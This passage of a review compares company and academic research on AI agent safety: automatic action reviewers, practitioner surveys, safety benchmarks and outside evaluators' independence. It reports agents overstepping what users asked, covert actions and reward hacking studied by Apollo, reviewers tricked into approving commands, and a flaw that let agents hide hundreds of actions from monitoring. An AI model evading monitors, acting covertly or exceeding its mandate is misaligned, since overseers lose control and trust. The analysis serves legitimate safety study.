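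One explanation offered for why nobody had adopted intent anchoring is that users don't value protection they can't see. Another is that unexplained refusals annoy them. Nobody has tested either explanation. Intent anchoring requires nothing extra of users, so the burden on them can't be the reason, but the developer's costs could be.

Their better argument doesn't depend on adoption. Suppose a user tells an agent to clean up a folder, and only she knows that one old file is the sole copy of a contract. Even a more capable model couldn't infer this from her request. The example shows that an agent must sometimes ask a person, but not that a person must approve every command. Wang and colleagues agree, and want models to filter decisions so that people see fewer of them.

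### Products that review actions automatically

Companies were already moving in this direction when Wang and colleagues finished their survey. On 24 March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced a preview of auto mode, which uses the classifier that later outperformed the hired testers. Willison's (2026) post of the same name quotes documentation that says the classifier decides whether an action "matches what you asked for". That is very close to Wang and colleagues' definition of intent anchoring, so their count of zero was doubtful even in April.

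They could reply that auto mode was only a preview on one paid plan, or that it is a form of runtime approval in which a model replaces the person. They concede that these two categories blur. Either way, their statement that no deployed system relies on a model alone to judge whether an action is safe was soon out of date.

In late April, OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. A separate agent reviews any action that would take Codex outside its sandbox, and considers both what the user wanted and the likely harm. In their illustration of use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay within the sandbox. Under manual approval, the user would have to review the other 720. The reviewing agent approves 713 of them and rejects seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue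 after four of the rejections, and asks the user after the other three.

Anthropic made auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans in August and said in October that it would do the same in most of its other Claude apps. Adoption is weak evidence of a mechanism's merit, because companies' choices shifted from human approval in the spring to automatic review by the autumn, while the mechanisms themselves changed much less. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to switch. It says that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although those teams may have been more productive anyway.

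The presence of a feature in a product is also weak evidence of how much people use it. Wang and colleagues counted Claude Code among the 15 products with runtime approval, but many of its users had largely opted out. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

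Automatic review has not removed the problems they identified. They warn that an attacker who can mislead an agent may also mislead the model that checks it, and OpenAI's testers found ways to make the reviewer approve commands it should have stopped. Trębacz and colleagues say that automatic review does not guarantee security or protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. In tests with artificial cases, it rejected 99.3% of prompt injections across three types, but only 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent went further than the user wanted.

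### What practitioners build

Products such as Claude Code are not typical of the agents most organisations run. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents between April and November 2025. They focused on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use.

Most of these agents were simple. In 68% of cases the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 70% of systems used an existing model without further training. Seventeen of the 20 teams interviewed used closed models, such as Claude or OpenAI's o3. One team's agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers, and another's helps engineers sort through software incidents. Most of the survey's respondents (66%) could wait minutes or longer for a response.

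The practitioners named reliability, which Pan and colleagues define as consistently correct behaviour over time, as their biggest problem. Evaluation and security were also serious difficulties. Teams mostly tried to make agents more reliable by restricting what the agents could do. Some kept old models running because newer ones would disrupt instructions and tests tuned to the old models' behaviour. Switching to a more capable model can therefore make a particular agent worse, and public benchmark rankings would not reveal this.

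Practitioners share these problems with academics but often approach them differently. Researchers publish many benchmarks, but 75% of the teams didn't use formal benchmarks and relied instead on experts or on comparing versions in use. In 74% of the systems, people did most of the evaluation. The builders' aims were also commercial. When asked why they had built an agent, 80% said productivity and only 12% said reducing risk.

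The frontier labs and the organisations that use their models also differ. OpenAI wants an automated researcher that works with little direction, while a typical team in this survey limited its agent to ten steps. "Company research" is therefore too broad a category for some comparisons. A bank that worries whether its agent fills in forms correctly may have more in common with a university group that studies reliability than with OpenAI.

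Pan and colleagues recruited people through their own networks, a Berkeley course and industry events, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates for the whole industry. They studied projects that had at least reached a pilot and had no comparison group of failed projects. The failed projects might have been equally simple, so the study can't show that simplicity made the others succeed. The data also predate the automatic reviewers of 2026, which let agents take many more steps before a person checks their work.

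### Academic safety benchmarks and whether they agree

Li and colleagues rate robustness and reliability as the risk that agent safety benchmarks cover least. Researchers who test for safety therefore give very little attention to the problem that practitioners put first, although capability tests may cover some of it.

They also ran 12 models on four safety benchmarks to check whether the benchmarks rank models in the same order. AgentHarm tests whether the agent will do something harmful when asked, such as commit fraud. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test resistance to prompt injection. ODCV-Bench gives the agent a target that it can reach more easily by breaking a rule.

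Li and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if the models' average ranks are all equal. They found $W = 0.10$. With $m$ rankings and no ties, $W$ gives the average correlation $\bar{r}$ between pairs of rankings:

$$\bar{r} = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1} = \frac{4 \times 0.10 - 1}{4 - 1} = -0.2$$

A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and −1 that they rank them in reverse order. An average of −0.2 means that a good rank on one benchmark did not predict a good rank on another. Unrelated rankings could produce this result ($p = 0.94$), so it isn't evidence that the benchmarks are negatively related. The test could also have missed weak agreement, because with four rankings of 12 models, the average correlation would have to exceed about 0.26 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

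A model can do well on one sound benchmark and badly on another. It may refuse to help a fraudster and still obey a hidden instruction in an email, because training it to refuse does little to help it tell data from instructions. No single benchmark can therefore show that one agent is safer than another in general. A company that publishes only one result could also choose the benchmark on which its model does best.

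Several common choices in benchmark design make the results harder to apply to real agents. Of the 40 benchmarks in Li and colleagues' catalogue, 24 measure only unsafe behaviour, so an agent that refused every request could get a perfect score. Only five use containers with real tools or live systems, and more realistic tests tend to report more unsafe behaviour than simpler tests of similar risks. Only 14 test for misbehaviour that arises from the task's incentives or the agent's own tendencies, although most incidents OpenAI reported in 2026 involved no attacker.

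Better models may change what a result means. In WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents, attackers at least partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases. They often failed to achieve their full aim because the agent wasn't capable enough to carry out their instructions. WASP calls this "security by incompetence". A more capable agent could therefore do worse on such a test without being easier to deceive.

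### The same judges on both sides

Company and academic research overlap more in method than in evidence. Both often use AI models to grade agents. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which examined 55 papers on evaluating agents, calls this the most common grading method in both commercial and academic benchmarks, and argues that researchers disclose too little about how reliable the grades are. Safety benchmarks are a partial exception. Of the 40 in Li and colleagues' catalogue, 28 use fixed rules, such as checking whether a file still exists, and only seven rely on a model to grade agents.

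Company and academic researchers who use the same method can make the same mistakes. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compares an automatic judge's results with independently reviewed human labels for an agent that serves real customers. When the judge marked a task complete, it was right 67% of the time, and it recognised only 54% of the completed tasks. Human reviewers alone recognised 73% of the completed tasks, but were right only 51% of the time when they marked a task complete. Together, the judge and the reviewers classified 82% of all cases correctly, compared with 76% for the judge alone and 68% for the reviewers alone.

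The researchers had no confidence intervals for these figures, so the ranking of the three approaches is uncertain. A usage log also doesn't show by itself whether an agent succeeded, because someone has to decide what counts as success. If a company and a university use the same flawed judge, their results could agree because both contain the judge's errors.

### Benchmarks and usage logs as evidence

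Public benchmarks and companies' usage logs answer different questions. Suppose a buyer wants to know how often a coding agent deletes files it should keep. A benchmark might put the agent in 200 situations in which deleting a file would be a tempting mistake, and find that it does so in 20 of them. A company's logs might show one such deletion in every 50,000 sessions. Both figures can be right, because

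$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{situation})$$

If the tempting situation comes up in one session out of 5,000, and the agent makes the mistake in 10% of those sessions, the harm occurs in one session out of 50,000. The benchmark estimates the 10% figure, but not how often the situation arises. The logs can show how often harm occurs overall, if somebody recognises it when it happens.

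If criminals found a new way to create the situation, and it started to occur in one session out of 50, the company's old logs would still show one harmful deletion in 50,000 sessions, while the true rate would have risen to one in 500. The benchmark would have given better warning. But if the situation almost never occurs, a developer who relied on the benchmark might spend months on the wrong problem.

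Companies know that ordinary use contains few dangerous cases. Trębacz and colleagues used real trajectories from inside OpenAI to measure how often the company's reviewer interrupts normal work. The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had also approved, though this figure depends on the users' judgement, and they may have approved some requests without reading them. To measure safety, the researchers mostly used artificial cases, as university researchers would.

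Outsiders can check benchmarks more easily than usage logs. Li and colleagues published their classifications and results, so anyone can dispute how they coded a benchmark or rerun the comparison. Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions, using data from accounts that had agreed to share it. Other researchers can question the study's design but can't regrade the sessions. Benchmarks are also easier to use across companies, because developers can all test their models on the same tasks, while customers of different products ask for different things.

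Benchmarks are more useful for comparing models and finding weaknesses before anyone exploits them, while logs are more useful for estimating how often things go wrong in normal work. Developers can combine the two, but university teams usually have only benchmarks.

### Papers with authors on both sides

Many papers don't belong clearly to either side. Wang and colleagues count CaMeL among the academic papers, although researchers at Google DeepMind helped design it. They also count NeMo Guardrails, a set of tools for controlling AI systems, both as an academic paper and as a plugin. By "academic" they evidently mean anything published as a paper, so part of the gap they describe between industry and academia is a gap between what people publish and what they put into products.

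Dividing the credit by author, as Strauss and colleagues do, doesn't fully solve the problem. *Measuring Agents in Production* has 25 authors: 15 at Berkeley, two at Stanford, two at the University of Illinois, two at IBM Research and four at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Strauss and colleagues' method would credit universities for 17 authors, or 0.68 of a paper, and companies for none, because neither IBM nor the bank is on their list. The paper would look entirely academic, although almost a quarter of its authors work for companies. Strauss and colleagues found "surprisingly little" co-authorship between their two groups, but they could observe it only among 11 institutions.

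*SafePro* (Zhou, Jangam and colleagues, 2026) would not appear in such a count, since the researchers work at two other Californian universities and eBay. They tested whether agents would carry out harmful professional tasks, such as writing a legal memo that hides a client's violations. They adapted 195 of their 275 tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of how well models do professional work. The rate of unsafe behavior ranged from 22.3% of tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 76.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

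The author list of a joint paper may also not reflect who contributed what. If three university researchers analyse data supplied by one company employee, three of the four authors are academics, but all of the evidence comes from the company. Pan and colleagues took some care over this by having only researchers with no ties to an organisation interview its staff. But the teams they interviewed still decided whether to take part, sometimes based on company policy.

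The group says on a page called *About Our Research Collaboration* that it hopes to steer research towards the most important industry problems "versus purely academic problems". This could help academics work on failures that matter in practice. It could also leave out problems that no company has an interest in solving, and a survey of people who build agents for productivity is unlikely to reveal them.

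## How independent outside researchers are

Outside researchers who want more information than a benchmark provides usually have to ask a company for it, and the company can attach conditions. The independence of their work depends on the answers to four questions. In the examples below, a university team wants to know how often a coding agent deletes files it should keep.

- Who chooses the research question? The company might offer its usage logs only if the team studies how fast the agent works.
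- Who pays? The company might fund the team for a year and then decide whether to renew.
- Who grants access? The company might show the team sessions in which users approved each command, but not those in which users had switched approvals off.
- Who decides on publication? The company might ask to read the paper first and remove the number of deleted files as confidential.

The more of these four decisions a company makes, the less independent of it the research is. But independent researchers aren't always well informed. A blogger with no ties to OpenAI is fully independent of it but can't inspect an unreleased model the way an OpenAI engineer can.

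A company that controls publication can mislead readers even if every published report is honest. For example, ten teams might examine the company's agents and five might find a serious problem. If the company blocks three of those five reports, the public sees seven, and only two of them (29%) describe a serious problem. If the teams can announce that the company blocked three reports, readers know the true share is between 20% and 50%. Evaluators therefore have good reason to bargain for the right to disclose redactions, even when they can't prevent them.

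### Grants, fellowships and public money

In 2023 OpenAI offered grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for research on agents. OpenAI set the topic and picked the winners, so it influenced the research mostly while applicants were deciding what to propose. Each agent in Kirgis and colleagues' first two shadow evaluations had $3,000 to spend on running the model. The smallest grant would have covered three such runs and the largest 33, if none of the money went to salaries. Grants this small pay for little research and won't make many research groups dependent on OpenAI.

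OpenAI's 2026 safety fellowship supports people rather than single projects. An early-career fellow may hope for a job at OpenAI afterwards, and a clause protecting the right to publish cannot remove that influence. Microsoft's programme pairs university researchers with Microsoft researchers, which gives the company a larger part in the research.

Funding from other sources avoids some of these problems. Schmidt Sciences does not sell agents, but it shares the June 2026 funding call with Google DeepMind, so a single programme can involve both philanthropic and company interests. Public funders also have their own aims. AI Forge belongs to DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, which is likely to prefer questions that matter to the military.

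METR is the clearest example of a financially independent evaluator. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that it takes no funding from AI companies and relies on individual donors, philanthropies and public bodies. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, about 710 times the size of OpenAI's largest agent grants. But according to METR's *Featured Research*, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (units of model use). METR could afford to buy the tokens itself, though it can get access to an unreleased model only from the developer.

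Public funding doesn't solve that problem either. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the publicly funded UK AI Security Institute tested its safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaw, but the institute could not properly test whether the final version of the safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The institute chose its own question, but its ability to answer it depended on what OpenAI let it test.

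### What outsiders can learn without permission

Researchers can avoid a company's conditions by using only what it has already made public. The AI Agent Index, published in 2026, recorded what developers disclosed about the design, abilities and safety of 30 prominent agents. Its researchers also wrote to the developers. The Index found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents (83%) and no information about third-party testing for 23 (77%).

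The index can't show how many agents went untested, because a developer that runs extensive tests and publishes none looks the same as one that runs none. A company can also improve its record by publishing one favourable result. But nobody can stop the researchers from publishing, and anyone can check their entries against the same public documents. The index is strong evidence of what customers and other researchers can find out.

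Questionnaires can supply some of the missing information, though the companies write the answers. In its reply to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and government institutes in Britain and the United States among the testers of its models. It said outside testers of o3 had received both early versions and the final candidates for release. The case of GPT-5.5 a year later suggests that testers can't count on the same access every time.

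OpenAI says it has supported outside testing since GPT-4 and that the outside teams use their own methods. Most of these tests looked at what a model could do shortly before its release. The Hugging Face breach, which happened during an internal OpenAI test, showed why outsiders might also need to see how a company trains, monitors and uses its models.

### The argument over publication

An embedded assessment is an evaluation by outside researchers who work inside a company with access to some of its internal systems. OpenAI ran a small trial of one from 21 July to 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI had people accompany them on site, and the devices it lent them never left the building,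 according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary, and the two organisations couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it. OpenAI said it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

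In September, Amodei called for outside evaluators who could publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Altman promised them "employee-like access". But on 5 October both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication, according to two anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

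The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors. One proposal would bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The fear has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

Readers often need confidential information to judge a risk. If a company turns off monitoring of its agents for an hour a day to save computing power, the schedule is a safety finding that is also useful to a competitor. A rule that lets the company remove anything commercially sensitive would therefore let it remove the finding.

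### What the four assessors will study

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced embedded assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. The one-page accord calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work. thezvi points out that the announcement did not mention Altman's promise.

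Apollo's assessment is the largest whose length is public. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work covertly against its developer's intentions. They will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that a model's written reasoning would reveal it. If all six work full time, they will spend about 500 person-days. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days each, or 18 person-days in total.

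Apollo can question intermediate versions of models and examine code, training data and reinforcement learning rewards. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold material for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data just because it looks bad. Apollo will publish two reports, from which OpenAI can remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions. Apollo may say how the redactions affect those conclusions.

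The rules on conversations are stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo over lunch that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo can't publish that on the engineer's word alone. It can look for proof in the monitoring records or ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the claim is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, so an engineer with a complaint about management may well keep quiet.

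Apollo also worked with OpenAI in 2025 to build tests for hidden misalignment and try out a training method that reduced covert actions by the o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). This experience is useful, but Apollo may now have to judge whether work it took part in was good enough.

METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It will have samples of the model at different stages of training, records of what the model did, and OpenAI's monitoring records. OpenAI chose the run, but METR decides what to look for in it. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that this assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment that METR proposed. The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would examine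 OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December checking how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which is getting a high score without doing the intended task. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part. They can request more access as they work, and Transluce will publish their requests and which ones OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings.

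Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. If one of the company's tests for deception caught 90% of cases with a released model but only 50% with an internal one, the committee would see both figures, while the public, including customers and academics, would see only the 90% and overestimate the test. This restriction is serious because internal models caused most of the trouble in the Hugging Face breach.

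Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. It will use its own software to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. Its findings will be mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish what it learns. thezvi thinks this resembles contract work, and that seems right. Such work may do more for safety than a critical report would, but it is closer to helping OpenAI than to checking on it. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the offer down.

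### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic announced its own terms for outside evaluators in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. Those in the highest tier have similar publishing rights and employee-level access. METR is in the highest tier, with six people. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviewed the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest.

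| | OpenAI's assessors | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Claims, a training run or a set of tests agreed in advance | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices |
| Internal systems | Selected models, data and records | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can use, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture |
| Staff | Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved | Anthropic's leaders have encouraged employees to work with METR directly |
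| Publication | OpenAI can redact confidential information, and Transluce can't report on internal-only models | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly |

METR's terms at Anthropic are better on every row, but this compares Anthropic's best arrangement with OpenAI's first ones. SecureBio has weaker publication rights than Transluce, which keeps editorial control of its report. A right to question redactions also has limits, since readers still can't see most of METR's best evidence on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

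Anthropic's first announced evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said that access comparable to an employee's would let embedded evaluators verify that a company was keeping its safety commitments, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Both firms expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in businesses trusting the technology. Critics of private AI auditors compare them to accounting firms, which have also faced conflicts between their clients' interests and the public's.

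### Objections to OpenAI's programme, and its reply

Most critics say the access is nothing like an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says employees "help you find your blind spots". An assessor who reads only the documents relevant to a claim will find problems that someone has already connected with that claim. They might not see a message about something odd in a training run, which could be the only trace of a warning like the one OpenAI's leaders missed before the Hugging Face breach.

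Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's, so OpenAI is falling short of what Altman promised, at least for now.

Another complaint, which thezvi notes, is that none of the four assessments tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, although Anthropic gives this as one of the main reasons to embed evaluators. An assessment can show that a monitor works well without showing whether staff turn it on, and OpenAI's monitors were not running on the tests that led to the breach.

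Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made similar criticisms. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. He wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Another, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access, although Altman had promised them far more. OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three over improper sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. Their dispute with the company is a reason for some caution, but they saw how it dealt with evaluators, and Transluce's published terms support their main point.

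Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. A study of training data needs different access from a study of tests, so different terms aren't a problem in themselves. But they make it hard to tell whether a restriction is due to the nature of the work or the company's reluctance to reveal something.

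OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The lack of standards explains why details such as attestations take time to settle, but Altman didn't make his promise conditional on standards. The plan for Transluce to carry out a longer second assessment in early 2027, with more models and deeper access, is better evidence that OpenAI means to expand the programme, though the details aren't final.

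### Can company-supported research be independent?

Some critics go further and argue that no study with a company's support can be independent.

1. A company that supports researchers with money or access can stop supporting them.
2. Researchers who need the support therefore have a reason not to displease the company.
3. That reason influences what they study, conclude or publish.
4. Research under such influence isn't independent.

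The threat of losing support is real but varies. A university that has already received a $50,000 grant risks little by publishing a critical paper, while an evaluator that exists to study unreleased models risks much more. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". But being too gentle can also hurt an evaluator, because donors and readers have little use for one that never finds fault.

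METR and Redwood's own account is evidence that developers influenced their report on the Hugging Face breach. They said that when making judgement calls in writing, editing and redacting it, they considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. They also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but said that apart from the redactions, they removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR takes no payment for such work, so the pressure came from its wish for companies to keep giving access to it and other outsiders.

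Researchers with company support sometimes publish unwelcome findings despite that pressure. METR judged in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected, for instance, that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic still gave METR its highest level of access in October. Fish and colleagues' study of pricing agents, which companies also supported, was also unflattering. These cases don't show how many unwelcome findings researchers softened or never looked for, since nobody publishes those.

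The argument also assumes that independence is all or nothing. If any influence destroys it, and access counts as support, then the UK AI Security Institute isn't independent when it tests a model before release, and almost no other outside research on unreleased models is either. That would give no reason to prefer Transluce's terms to Goodfire's. A more useful conclusion is that support creates pressure, and that some arrangements reduce it more than others.

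A pooled fund reduces the financial pressure a donor can put on researchers. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money but doesn't run the fund, so it can't punish a research team for a critical paper by cutting off its grant. It could still decline to contribute again, which would hurt every team a little, and the fund's managers might keep that in mind. This influence is weaker if many donors give similar amounts.

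An outside panel can stop a company from picking friendly applicants, but it has little control over the topic, because it can only choose among proposals written to fit the company's call for proposals. If the call is about protecting agents from attackers, even an independent panel will see few proposals on whether the company should be selling the agents.

A guarantee of publication protects readers most directly, and METR's right to publish without Anthropic's approval comes close to one. But a guarantee covers only what researchers have found. The Hugging Face investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had noticed gaps in the data. If they had missed the gaps, their report would have been less accurate, even with a guarantee that they could publish it.

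A company could accept all three safeguards and still decide what outsiders see. For example, METR wrote the public text of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) after each company had approved which non-public facts it could include. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they inspect. But examiners have legal powers, so a bank doesn't choose them or negotiate what they may read. The comparison therefore supports critics who want governments to require such access.

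Researchers also don't have to keep their distance from a company to be independent of it. A history of the International Monetary Fund's Independent Evaluation Office, which reviews the Fund from within, says evaluators shouldn't be so detached that they avoid dealing with staff. It also says that independent evaluators can't last long where their work endangers their careers or livelihoods, and that they need institutional safeguards. On this view, six METR employees with desks at Anthropic could be quite independent, depending on what would happen to them after a report that Anthropic disliked.

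### What is left for universities

None of OpenAI's four assessors is a university, and neither are METR, SecureBio and Faculty, the evaluators Anthropic has announced. The terms may partly explain this. An assessor needs staff who can move into a company's office for weeks or months, pass its screening and omit anything it considers confidential from their reports. That last requirement could conflict with a doctoral student's obligation to publish a thesis that examiners can check. A ban on working with two companies at once would also be awkward for a department whose members have projects with several.

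A professor with a permanent post doesn't need OpenAI's goodwill to keep it, which gives universities an advantage over most evaluators. Academics can examine the assessors' published reports, question their statistics, and, where the methods are public, repeat the tests on released models. Transluce says that embedded assessments can't replace public research and that it supports wider access for other researchers.

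OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None of them covers how agents affect prices, jobs or the quality of medical advice. Universities already publish more than companies on medicine and misinformation, but studying agents' effects properly requires records of how people use them. The new arrangements don't give academics access to such records, and even METR can't see customer data at Anthropic. Embedded assessments may therefore improve public knowledge of how companies train and monitor agents without improving knowledge of ordinary use.

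### Legal protection for good-faith research

Researchers who test released products face a different obstacle, because the terms of service may forbid the tests. A student who wants to know whether an agent will help with fraud has to ask it to help with fraud, and the company's software sees the same request a fraudster would make. In 2024 an open letter, "A Safe Harbor for Independent AI Evaluation", asked companies to protect such work. It had more than 200 signatories, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*.

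The letter's supporters said that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney often prohibited research into their models' weaknesses. 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell'AI* reports that a company could close a researcher's account or even sue, and that researchers had no formal way to appeal a suspension. Some companies enforced the rules more strictly than others, but even a small risk of suspension could deter someone who needed the account for other research.

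The letter's signatories asked for a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith, and a technical one, which protects their accounts and gives researchers fairer access. They also wanted direct channels for reporting flaws, so that researchers would not have to embarrass a company on social media to get its attention.

Criminals could claim to be researchers, but a company could reduce this risk by protecting only people who follow set rules, such as reporting flaws to it before publishing them, leaving other users' data alone and stopping once they have shown that a weakness exists. A university ethics board could vouch for a project in advance. Some criminals might still qualify, but they can already open ordinary accounts, and the protection would not cover anyone who committed fraud.

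A safe harbour is harder to offer for research on agents, because agents act on other people's systems. OpenAI can promise not to sue a student who tricks its agent into attacking a website, but it can't make that promise for the website's owner. Researchers would still have to run such tests in a sandbox or get the owner's consent. Realistic tests are what agent research needs most, and a safe harbour would do the least to make them possible.

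It would, however, improve the answers to three of the four questions. Researchers could choose what to test, use any funder's money and publish the results without asking the developer. They would still have access only to released products.

In September 2026, evaluators issued a second letter asking that researchers who work inside companies have independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Retaliation will be hard to prove, because a company that dislikes a report can let a six-week agreement expire and choose a different evaluator next time, without suing anyone or closing an account.
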